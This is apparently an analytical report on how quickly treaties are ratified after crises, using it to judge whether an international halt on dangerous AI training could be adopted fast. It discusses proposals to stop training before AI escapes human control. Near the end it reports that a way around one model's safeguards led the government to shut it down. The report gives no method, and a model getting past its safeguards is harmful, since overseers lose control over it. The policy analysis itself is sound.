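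The 2009 inquiry had recommended that, in cases like this, ministers explain why each part of a bill is urgent. It also recommended a presumption in favour of a sunset clause, under which the law lapses unless Parliament renews it, and a review within one or at most two years. The government refused both the sunset clause and the review for the 2020 Act, arguing that the Act implemented an international treaty.

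Its objection to the sunset clause had merit, because Britain would have breached its obligations if the domestic law had lapsed while the treaty was still binding. The same reasoning does not rule out a review. The committee replied that, although Parliament could not amend the treaty, the way the Act rewrote domestic law had "significant and potentially long-lasting constitutional implications" (UK Parliament, *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU Future Relationship Bill*, 2020).

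The House of Lords Constitution Committee has since taken a harder line. Its more recent conclusions, collected in *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025), include the view that fast-tracking is inappropriate for changes meant to be permanent. By that standard, Parliament should not approve an indefinite AI halt in a day. Negotiators could meet the objection by putting the sunset clause in the treaty itself, so that the international obligation and the domestic law would end together unless parliaments renewed them. The eurozone's first rescue fund had a similar time limit, which helped the German law survive in court. However, the same court later refused to accept urgency as a general reason for bypassing most members of parliament.

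Parliaments can also choose timetables between one day and several months. Ruth Fox told the 2009 inquiry that many fast-tracked bills had moved faster than they needed to. Under a rarely used British procedure, the two houses can begin work on identical bills at the same time, which can save up to a month. Ministers used a version of it in 1972 to take over the government of Northern Ireland. Sir Joseph Pilling, then an official, recalled that ministers could not accept any amendment, because the two texts had to stay the same. The committee decided that the drawbacks generally outweighed the time saved.

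It was more interested in getting bills to committees and outside experts before the formal stages began, which it thought possible in all but the most extreme circumstances. Denmark's parliament did something similar for the NATO accessions, debating the draft protocols four weeks before the allies signed them. Governments and researchers have discussed limits on AI training for years, so a minister who wanted a one-day vote on a halt would have to explain why Parliament had not seen a draft sooner.

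## Crises that did not bring quick ratification

A draft prepared in advance and a one-day vote help only if governments agree on the text and want to be bound by it. In four cases since the mid-1990s, governments did not bring an agreement into force quickly despite a pandemic, a financial crisis or long public pressure. Three of the four agreements are still not in force.

Ratification can be delayed because negotiators fail to agree on a text or because a state whose approval is required refuses to ratify. Pressure can also fade before legislators vote, and an agreement with few determined opponents may then wait for years because nobody makes it a priority.

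| Agreement | Source of pressure | Main obstacle | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic agreement, adopted May 2025 | Covid-19, an international emergency from January 2020 | No agreed text for an annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines | Not open for signature |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted September 1996 | Decades of protest against nuclear testing | Necessary states refuse to ratify | Not in force |
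| IMF quota reform, approved December 2010 | The global financial crisis of 2008–2009 | Pressure faded before the US Congress voted | In force since January 2016 |
| ESM reform, signed early 2021 | The eurozone debt crisis a decade earlier | Italy refuses, and the pressure had already faded | Not in force |

### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign yet

The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency in January 2020. Its members did not set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement until 22 months later, in December 2021, according to IISD.

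In May 2024, a year after WHO declared an end to the emergency, the negotiators reported that they had not reached consensus. They had worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The draft in WHO's report to that month's World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, marked passages with initial agreement in green and those where views were converging in yellow. Much of the rest was in brackets.

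After 13 formal rounds, negotiators finished the main text of the Pandemic Agreement on 16 April 2025. In the World Health Assembly's committee on 19 May, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement*. The full assembly adopted it the next day.

The vote was easier because negotiators had left the hardest question, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (WHO, 2026). It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas.

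Countries disagree about what they should get in return for sharing pathogens. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal from the African countries to keep samples and data under national or regional control. Manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using the samples or data. Algeria, speaking for the group, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of the countries that supply the material.

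Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, blames the delay partly on richer countries' reluctance to require a binding contract at the time of access. Some participants think manufacturers could get genetic sequences elsewhere, which would give the supplying countries less leverage than they suppose. Pakistan replied that getting a sequence elsewhere does not replace timely and traceable access under agreed rules.

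Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The assembly gave them another year, with the option of a special session in 2026, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, and negotiators planned further rounds for January, February and March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027.

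If they succeed, and states then ratify as quickly as they did the High Seas Treaty, which took two years to collect its 60 ratifications, the agreement will enter into force around mid-2029. That would be more than nine years after WHO declared the emergency.

The missing text is the direct obstacle, but fading pressure has made it easier for states to keep disagreeing. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the November round that the annex had "strong political support", and heads of government had called for its completion a few weeks before. Yet Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported for Third World Network that after the September round a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. They may have had a point, since a poor system could last for decades, but this would have been hard to say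 in public in 2020.

Governments changed WHO's existing health regulations faster. They adopted the amendments in 2024, and Think Global Health gave September 2025 as the date they would take effect. Such amendments bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so they do not need ratification. The Security Council's resolution after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was also a quicker way to make a binding rule without ratification.

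Negotiators of an AI halt might be tempted to adopt general principles first and leave the definition of prohibited training to an annex. They could then announce an agreement within months, but no state would have an obligation it could ratify. They might also face a similar argument over benefits, because countries without leading AI developers could ask for guaranteed access to existing systems in return for agreeing not to build their own.

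### The treaty that needs 44 particular states

The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear tests legal. Serious talks on a ban covering all tests began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus. In June 1996 the chairman presented a final draft that most members were ready to support.

India refused to join a consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to *History of the Treaty*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, India objected that the treaty did not commit nuclear-armed states to a timetable for eliminating their weapons. It also objected to what it called an unprecedented requirement that 44 named states, including India, ratify the treaty before it could enter into force.

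*30 years later* (2026), by the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons IPPNW, recounts that the Geneva talks ended without unanimity on 9 August. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote and did so on 10 September. Supporters of the treaty had got around India's refusal to agree to the text in 32 days. But they had kept the rule that India must ratify it, so India could still keep the treaty from taking effect.

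By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, 35 have done so. The UN lists the other nine as the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Countries outside the 44 are still ratifying, but this does not bring entry into force any closer. Tonga did so in July 2026, the last Pacific state to ratify (CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*).

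The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2021). It would have failed even if approval had required a simple majority instead of two-thirds. Opponents objected to the substance of the treaty, arguing that a ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that rivals could cheat without detection. Later events did not remove those objections.

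Repeated nuclear tests did not lead the United States to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the year before the Senate voted on the treaty, and North Korea held six tests, the last in September 2017. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010, and he focused on the New START treaty instead. Supporters held 13 conferences between 1999 and 2023 to speed up ratification.

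The threshold also gives each of the nine states less reason to ratify. Even if the Senate approved the treaty tomorrow, it would not enter into force until the other eight ratified, so no government can bind the others by ratifying first. A threshold of 35 would have avoided this problem, but the United States, Russia and China would still be free to test. Governments designing an AI halt would also have to choose between a threshold that a few states can block and one that leaves major powers unbound.

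The test ban has had some effect without entering into force. Its organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. But this restraint is informal, and Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. President Trump announced that he had ordered tests, but his energy secretary said no nuclear explosions were planned, and none had taken place by September 2026.

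### The IMF during and after the panic

The IMF lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments. Its members pay contributions called quotas, which also largely determine their votes. Major changes need 85% of the votes, and the United States has almost 17%, so no major change can pass without American consent. The administration often needs Congress's permission to give that consent.

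Congress moved quickly at the height of the global financial crisis. Leaders of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) agreed on 2 April 2009 to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Sanford and Weiss, 2009) reports that the White House asked Congress for the American share on 12 May. The House voted on 16 June and the Senate on 18 June, 77 days after the G20 agreement and 37 days after the request. Congress authorised up to $100 billion for the New Arrangements to Borrow, a fund the IMF can draw on when its quotas are not enough.

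The same bill also accepted an amendment to the IMF's founding articles that had been pending since 1997. Members with 78% of the votes had already accepted it, so American consent was enough to pass the required 85% (IMF, 2009). Congress also authorised a package of voting reforms that it had received in November 2008 but not taken up. Neither measure was essential to fighting the crisis, but being in a bill that Congress urgently wanted to pass helped both.

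In December 2010, after the worst of the panic had passed, the IMF's governors approved a larger reform. It would double quotas, shift more than 6% of quota shares to emerging economies such as China and Brazil, and make all the seats on the executive board elected. The reform needed consent from three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. Most members had approved it by 2015, when the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* noted that American consent would be enough to meet the threshold.

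The IMF quota reform required little of the United States. It would move about $57 billion of existing American commitments from the supplementary fund into the US quota, without raising the total, and leave the American veto intact. Opponents argued that the IMF had found other ways to raise money in a crisis and did not need larger quotas. They also doubted that emerging economies supported the IMF's existing norms. Congress had strengthened the first argument in 2009 by enlarging the supplementary fund, which made the permanent reform seem less necessary.

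The Obama administration asked Congress to approve the IMF reform in its budget requests for 2014, 2015 and 2016. The first of those budget years began almost three years after the IMF governors' vote. In spring 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, senators added the reform to a Ukraine aid bill, but Congress removed it before passing the bill. The crisis did not speed approval because Congress could send aid to Ukraine without changing the IMF.

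Congress approved the IMF's quota and governance reform on 18 December 2015 (IMF, 2015), as part of a large spending bill. In return, legislators required the Treasury to seek an end to a rule that had let the IMF lend to Greece despite doubts about its debts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015). They also required the American representative to consult Congress before approving large loans. The reform's central amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016). That was 39 days after Congress acted and more than five years after the IMF's governors voted.

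The two votes are a useful comparison because the institution, the legislature and the veto were the same. Urgency was not the only difference, though, because Republicans, who were more sceptical of the IMF, won control of the House in November 2010. Party opposition therefore explains some of the delay. But these opponents were willing to accept the reform in exchange for reporting rules, so during a panic they might have settled for less, and sooner.

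### Italy and the reform of the euro rescue fund

Eurozone governments signed a treaty in early 2021 to reform the ESM, which would let the fund act as last-resort lender to the system that winds up failing banks. All the fund's members must ratify the change. Italy's lower house voted against it in December 2023, and by 9 November 2026 Italy was the only member that had not ratified it and showed no sign of intending to, according to *Mes*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The agency also reported that Bulgaria, the fund's newest member, had ratified the reform.

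Italy's refusal is the legal obstacle, and the lack of pressure helps explain why it can keep refusing with few consequences. In June 2026, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the eurozone's finance ministers, called the delay a missed opportunity for Europe but said the existing treaty already let the fund play its important role (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). Investors had little reason to fear for the euro if Italy waited another year.

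In October 2011, Slovakia's parliament rejected the enlargement of the eurozone's first rescue fund but approved it two days later. Italy's rejection of the ESM treaty reform has stood for almost three years. Italy ratified the original ESM treaty 225 days after signing it in 2012, when Italian borrowing costs were part of the crisis. The reform has different contents and needs approval from a different Italian government, so urgency may not explain the whole difference. A 90% threshold like the original treaty's would not have let the reform take effect without Italy, because Italy's share of the capital was large enough to block the original treaty too.

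### Were these acute enough to count?

Someone who thinks governments could ratify an AI halt in time might reply that governments move quickly when they must. On this view, these cases prove little, because nobody expected a catastrophe if the Senate rejected the test ban or Italy ignored a banking backstop.

The reply needs a definition of an acute crisis that is independent of how quickly governments acted. Otherwise any slow case can be dismissed as not acute enough. A fair definition would call a crisis acute, for a particular agreement, if serious harm is under way or likely within weeks and the agreement would reduce that harm. It would be based on what governments knew at the time and would apply to fast and slow ratifications alike.

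This standard excludes the test ban and the ESM reform. The IMF reform is harder to judge. The eurozone crisis was at its worst in 2011 and 2012, when the IMF was lending to several of the countries involved. But the IMF could draw on its supplementary funds, so the delay probably did not leave a borrower without help.

Covid-19 is harder to dismiss as a counterexample. In 2020 and 2021 people were dying in large numbers, and binding rules on sharing samples and vaccines could have saved some of them. Health ministries were overwhelmed, which may be why governments did not begin negotiating sooner, but that is also a reason to doubt that governments can write a treaty during an emergency. By the time they had a text, it addressed the next pandemic rather than Covid-19, so the crisis no longer met the definition.

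The same standard would also exclude some of the agreements that were ratified quickly. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents could do nothing about the radiation already released from Chernobyl, and states moved quickly on the Paris Agreement and the New START extension because of deadlines rather than emergencies. The NATO accessions meet the standard, since Finland and Sweden feared Russia while they waited, but Turkey and Hungary still delayed ratification.

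Whether an AI incident met the definition would depend largely on what happened after the first few days. If other developers were about to finish similar systems, the danger would still be growing and a halt could reduce it. But if engineers shut the system down and no other developer seemed close to building one, governments would be negotiating about a future accident, as they are with the pandemic annex. Each month without another incident would then make it easier to put off a decision.

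## What the fast cases share and how rare they are

The table ranks the agreements by how soon they entered into force after signature. If governments adopted or agreed a text instead of signing it, the time is counted from the date they did so. The last column is a rough judgement of the burden each agreement placed on the states it bound. The founding of the eurozone's first rescue fund (EFSF) comes last because it took effect in stages.

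| Agreement | Trigger or deadline | Signed or agreed | In force | Days from signature | Days from trigger | Who had to agree | Text beforehand? | Cost to those bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START extension | Expiry, 5 Feb 2021 | 26 Jan 2021 | 3 Feb 2021 | 8 | – | 2 named states | Yes | Nothing new |
| Nuclear accident notification | Chernobyl, 26 Apr 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | 31 | 184 | Any 3 | Guidelines | Very low |
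| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis, Oct 1962 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 66 | About 350 | 3 named states | Yes | Moderate |
| EFSF enlargement | Eurozone crisis, no single date | 21 Jul 2011 | 18 Oct 2011 | 89 | – | All 17 | Partly | High |
| UK–EU trade deal | End of transition, 31 Dec 2020 | 30 Dec 2020 | 1 May 2021 | 122 | – | UK and EU | No | Moderate |
| Nuclear accident assistance | Chernobyl | 26 Sep 1986 | 26 Feb 1987 | 153 | 306 | Any 3 | Guidelines | Low |
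| Paris Agreement | US election, 8 Nov 2016 | 22 Apr 2016 | 4 Nov 2016 | 196 | – | 55 with 55% of emissions | Yes | Set by each state |
| ESM treaty | Greek request, 23 Apr 2010 | 2 Feb 2012 | 27 Sep 2012 | 238 | 888 | States with 90% of capital | No | High |
| Finland's NATO accession | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 Feb 2022 | 5 Jul 2022 | 4 Apr 2023 | 273 | 404 | All 30 | Yes | High if attacked |
| Sweden's NATO accession | Invasion of Ukraine | 5 Jul 2022 | 7 Mar 2024 | 611 | 742 | All 31 | Yes | High if attacked |
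| Article 136 amendment | Greek request | 25 Mar 2011 | 1 May 2013 | 768 | 1,104 | All 27 | No | None |
| Terrorist financing | Attacks of 11 Sep 2001 | 10 Jan 2000 | 10 Apr 2002 | 821 | 211 | Any 22 | Yes | Moderate |
| Nuclear safety | Chernobyl | 17 Jun 1994 | 24 Oct 1996 | 860 | 3,834 | 22, including 17 with reactors | Codes and guides | Moderate |
| IMF quota reform | Financial crisis, 2008–2009 | Dec 2010 | 26 Jan 2016 | Over 5 years | About 7 years | Three-fifths of members, with 85% of votes | No | Low |
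| ESM reform | None acute | Early 2021 | Not in force | – | – | All members | Existing treaty | Low |
| Comprehensive test ban | None acute | 1996 | Not in force | – | – | 44 named states | Earlier drafts | High |
| Pandemic agreement | Covid-19, Jan 2020 | Not yet open | Not in force | – | – | Any 60 | No | Moderate |
| EFSF founding | Greek request | 7 Jun 2010 | In stages | – | – | States with 90% of guarantees | No | High |

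Nine of these agreements entered into force within a year of signature, which is quick by ordinary standards. Mazzega, in *Environmental ratification moves*, found that half of 49 environmental treaties took more than 1,615 days to go from adoption to entry into force.

Only four agreements were fast when counted from the event that triggered them: the two Chernobyl conventions on notification and assistance, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the terrorist financing convention. Only the first three were fast on both measures. Each needed just three ratifications to enter into force, drew on an existing draft or guidelines, and let states continue most of what they were already doing. The founding of the EFSF nearly qualifies, since ministers signed its agreement 45 days after Greece asked for help.

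### Five explanations

A text drafted beforehand shortens the time between trigger and signature. All four agreements that were in force within a year of their trigger had a draft or official guidelines to build on, while the ESM treaty had neither and took 888 days. The EFSF is an exception, because officials wrote its framework agreement in about a month. But a finished text does not help if a state whose ratification is required objects. The comprehensive test ban treaty has had a finished text for 30 years and is still not in force, and Sweden's protocol took longer to enter into force than Finland's, although the wording was the same.

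The five agreements that needed only two or three ratifications all entered into force within 153 days of signature. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, a statistical study of how long trade agreements take to negotiate and ratify, also recommends bilateral agreements over multilateral ones. The main exceptions, which are not in the table, are some investment treaties studied by Haftel and Thompson that languish despite needing only two ratifications. Requiring fewer ratifications reduces the number of states that can hold up a treaty, but it doesn't give those states a reason to ratify quickly.

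When an agreement can enter into force without every state's ratification, it saves the time the last states would have taken. If 28 ratifications had been enough, Sweden's protocol would have entered into force 510 days sooner and Finland's 172 days sooner. The ESM treaty's 90% rule saved only six days, because Estonia ratified soon after Germany. The EFSF enlargement needed all 17 eurozone states and still took only 89 days. The nuclear safety convention did not need unanimity but took more than two years, because too few states were ready to ratify it. The IMF's 85% threshold does not help when the United States has not ratified, because the threshold cannot be met without it.

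Deadlines worked when missing them had automatic consequences, as with the expiry of New START and the end of the Brexit transition. The US election put similar pressure on governments to ratify the Paris Agreement. Targets that governments set for themselves were weaker, and governments missed them for the ESM treaty and the pandemic agreement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took 66 days even though it had no deadline.

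The last explanation is that states ratify quickly when a duty is light or serves their immediate interest. A light duty alone explains little, since the Article 136 amendment cost governments nothing but took 768 days, and Congress took five years to approve the IMF reform, which required little of the United States. Eurozone states, meanwhile, took on very large financial risks within months. Heavier duties do seem to slow ratification on average, as Onderco and Vignoli found for disarmament treaties and *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found for deeper trade agreements.

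Immediate interest fits more of the cases, including the eurozone's guarantees and most of the NATO ratifications. But it is hard to test, because almost any quick ratification can be explained afterwards by saying the state must have wanted it. A fair test would identify each government's interests before it acted. Even then, Turkey would be a difficult case, because it supported NATO enlargement but gained by delaying.

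The five features often occur together, so 18 agreements are too few to separate their effects. The notification convention had all of them except a clear deadline. Comparing agreements that share a trigger is more informative. The differences between the notification and safety conventions, and between Finland's and Sweden's accessions, suggest that what matters most before signature is drafting and how demanding the obligations are, and after it, individual states with a veto.

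A sixth explanation might be that an international organisation already existed. *Economic Crises and Institutions for Regional Economic Cooperation* (Henning, 2011) compared six economic crises and concluded that a standing secretariat helps governments build institutions afterwards but is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. The table supports this, since the International Atomic Energy Agency hosted both the fast notification convention and the slow safety convention, and the World Health Organization is hosting the unfinished pandemic talks.

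### The arithmetic of unanimity

Twenty-eight of 30 NATO parliaments approved the Finnish and Swedish accessions within three months. If each state in a future agreement had the same chance of approving in that time, and the states decided independently, the chance that all *n* states would approve in time would be (28/30)ⁿ. That is 87% for two states, 50% for ten and 13% for thirty.

An agreement that needs all thirty approvals has an even chance of succeeding only if each state is about 98% likely to approve. Lowering the threshold is much easier. If any 27 of the thirty are enough, the agreement has an 86% chance of succeeding. A 90% threshold therefore makes a thirty-state agreement about as likely to succeed as a two-state agreement, provided that no particular state is indispensable.

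In practice, states rarely decide independently. A shared threat can prompt many parliaments to act at once, and Mazzega notes that states also expect reciprocity and press each other to join. In the extreme case, all thirty states would respond identically to the same signal, and they would all approve 93% of the time.

Dependence can also make unanimity less likely, because late ratifiers can hold out for concessions, as Turkey did. Mazzega describes ratification as sometimes being a bargaining chip, citing Russia, which reportedly ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to gain entry to the World Trade Organization. If exactly two of the thirty states always held out, but a different two each time, each state would still approve 28 times in 30, yet the group would never be unanimous.

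The true chance for thirty states could therefore be anywhere from zero to 93%. For two states it must be between 87% and 93%, so it depends much less on how their decisions are connected.

The calculation also assumes that every state is equally likely to approve. In NATO, most allies were almost certain to approve quickly, but Turkey and Hungary were not. If 28 states each have a 99% chance and the other two have 14% each, the average chance is still 28 in 30, but the chance that all thirty approve drops from 13% to about 1.5%. Knowing which states are reluctant is therefore more useful than knowing the average.

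### Crises that leave no ratification date

Selection bias makes the agreements in the table a poor guide to how often crises produce fast treaties. Most of them are well known because governments completed them, while a crisis that produced no treaty has no signature or ratification date and so does not appear in a treaty database.

The financial support fund planned after the oil shock of 1973–74 shows how easily people forget failed agreements. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a safety net for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that had trouble paying for oil. Governments swiftly agreed in spring 1975 to create a $25 billion fund. But private banks were increasingly lending the oil exporters' earnings to the countries that needed them, and the sense of crisis faded. The US Congress saw little need for a second institution alongside the IMF and never approved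 the agreement, which Henning calls "nearly forgotten". If Congress had acted in 1975, the agreement might now be a standard example of a fast crisis treaty.

Large treaty datasets do not solve the problem. Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, collected the ratification records of 350 treaties deposited with the United Nations since 1945. They found that only 7% of the recorded commitments were signatures without ratification. But the UN tables they used leave out states that neither signed nor ratified a treaty, and cannot include treaties that governments never finished writing.

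Selection bias can also distort explanations of why agreements succeed. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) argue in *International Nonregimes* that research on international agreements has no control group because it mostly studies successes. A feature shared by every success may be just as common among failures. For example, expert networks appear important in creating environmental treaties, but they have also been active on coral reefs, where governments have not negotiated a treaty. The same doubt applies to the five explanations above. Drafts may be common among fast treaties simply because officials draft agreements on most serious problems.

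### What a fair denominator would be

To estimate how often crises lead to fast ratification, researchers would need a list of crises chosen without regard to their outcomes. The list could include every event in a given period that met a fixed definition of an acute crisis and that several states could have addressed better together. For each event, researchers would record whether governments opened talks, agreed on a text, signed it and brought it into force within, say, a year. Binding action without ratification, such as a Security Council resolution, would need its own category.

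To keep the list manageable, Dimitrov and colleagues suggest counting the absence of an agreement only where all states could have gained from one and at least one other condition favoured it, such as pressure from civil society or support from a dominant power. This would exclude problems such as street litter, on which nobody would expect a treaty, but include deforestation, on which governments have repeatedly failed to agree a binding convention since 1990.

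Some researchers already start from crises. The International Crisis Behavior project (ICB) has compiled one of the longest lists, and its *Version 16* covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) used an earlier version to examine how different kinds of mediation affected the chance of a formal agreement. The *MICendings codebook* (2023) describes a dataset of militarised confrontations that distinguishes those ending in a written treaty from those ending in a joint communiqué, an exchange of letters or no agreement.

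These sources count failures as well as successes, as a fair denominator must. But they deal with military confrontations, so they do not cover Chernobyl or Covid-19. They also focus on how a confrontation ended, and an agreement that stops the fighting may not need ratification.

Henning's study comes closer because it covers regional economic crises since 1970 and deliberately includes those after which institutions weakened or did not develop. Substantial institution building followed in Europe and East Asia, which account for three of the six cases. This proportion can't be used as a success rate for fast ratification, because Henning counts informal arrangements as well as treaties, and some of them took years. East Asian governments, for example, set up a network of currency loans in 2000, three years after the Asian financial crisis began.

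*The Short and Long(er) of It* (2020), which uses a larger sample of thirty regional economic organisations over four decades, found that their scope and structure stayed much the same immediately after economic crises and grew only in later years. It attributes the early stagnation to protectionist pressure, nationalist public feeling and political instability. The study measures how organisations develop rather than ratification, but it is still evidence against assuming that a crisis usually speeds up cooperation.

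No published study appears to have measured how often acute crises of all kinds lead to a treaty in force within a set time. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* estimates negotiation time from five groups of past cases, then adjusts the estimate, mainly on the expectation that fear of catastrophe will make decision-makers hurry. A fair count of past crises would help to determine how large that adjustment should be.

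### How much can these cases show?

A trial count of ten crises shows how uncertain any estimate of how rare the fast cases are would be. Four of them led to a new multilateral agreement that was operating within about a year: the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Greek debt crisis, which led to the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). Five did not: the oil shock of 1973–74, the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after which Finland joined NATO in 404 days. After the tsunami, supporters of a general treaty on disaster relief still hoped it would be adopted by 2027, according to IE University's *When Disasters Strike, The World Still Wings It*.

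The global financial crisis could count either way, because the US Congress approved an old IMF amendment quickly but the main reform slowly.

Counting it as a failure gives four successes in ten, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74% even if these ten were a random sample of crises. They are not, and most of the missing cases are probably failures, since quick treaties are easier to find than crises that produced no treaty. If a thorough search found another thirty comparable crises without a fast agreement, the rate would fall to 10%.

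A stricter definition of success leaves fewer cases. The notification convention came too late to help with Chernobyl, and the EFSF was an agreement among close partners. Only the Limited Test Ban Treaty required rivals to stop doing something that each considered militarily valuable, and it is uncertain how much the missile crisis contributed to it. The treaty shows that rivals can reach an agreement quickly, but a single case provides almost no evidence of how often to expect this.

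## Could crisis speed replace advance ratification of an AI halt?

Governments could ratify a halt to dangerous AI training now and leave it dormant, or wait for an emergency and try to move as quickly as the three nuclear powers did in 1963. Researchers have published detailed plans for both.

### Rules in place before the danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Countries that joined, including at least the United States and China, would agree to stop potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. The public AI safety institutes that several governments had set up to test advanced models would decide when AI had reached that point. A developer could still train a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a limit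 borrowed from nuclear reactors.

The proposal is to set these rules early because progress can come in jumps. Another invention as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might let developers reach human-level AI within a few months of training. That would leave very little time to write a treaty.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into a list of provisions. The treaty would set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, at a level chosen by safety institutes. Earlier proposals had suggested anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a chip performs), a ten-thousandfold range. Developers above the threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. Audits and reporting would begin as soon as the treaty applied,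 but governments would have to make sure that development paused only if a safety institute judged a model's risk unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, does not want to wait for a trigger. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The parties would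 also restrict research into more efficient training, which would otherwise make the limit ineffective.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons against delaying a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. A ban on training is enough only while no dangerous system exists. Once one does, governments must also control who runs it, which takes more invasive inspection. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

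Even so, the draft comes with a hypothetical, gradual path of six stages. The two countries would start with a joint declaration, for example against using AI to attack each other's power grids. They would then open secure channels between officials, give notice of large training runs and test ways to verify limits. The binding agreement would come only in the fourth stage, and the last two stages would cover research on safety and, eventually, building superintelligence safely.

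MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, accepts that the political will is missing but argues that an alarming crisis or near miss could quickly create it. MIRI is therefore also counting on crisis speed to some extent, and it wants a text ready for leaders to use when that happens.

### A deal in two to four weeks

*The Scramble*, a 2026 essay, argues that if a US president became seriously worried about superintelligence and called AI company leaders and security advisers to the White House, a treaty would be an unlikely first response. Treaties take years, according to the essay, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three to negotiate and two more to take effect. The essay argues that the meeting would probably be more like the Cuban missile crisis, in which about fifteen people made the main decisions over thirteen days with poor information.

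In this account, the US government would spend two to four weeks arranging an interim deal with China to gain roughly three months. The deal would aim to stop AI development short of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check one another's compliance. The deal would rest mainly on executive action, and both governments would verify it with methods they already trust, such as satellites, spies and inspections of the few data centres large enough to matter. A lasting agreement, more like a treaty, would follow, perhaps with Congress involved.

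The missile crisis is a good example of leaders making a quick bargain, but a weaker one of leaders reaching a lasting agreement. The test ban treaty entered into force almost a year later, after another attempt to agree on inspections failed. American photographs also showed the missile sites plainly, whereas satellites can find a very large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access to tell the difference.

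### The case for relying on a crisis

An AI halt could start with just the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect these two to be able to bring in most other countries through influence, access to AI services or sanctions. Agreements that needed only two or three states were among the fastest in the historical record. Other countries could not delay the start of this halt by withholding ratification, as Turkey and Hungary did with Sweden's accession to NATO.

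Presidents and cabinets can also act before legislators do. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on a Friday, according to the newsletter *AI #173*. Officials had learned from Amazon of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's staff were in Washington for talks by Monday. This was much faster than any ratification, but it involved one government, one company and models that already existed, so it does not show that a president could stop all large training runs.

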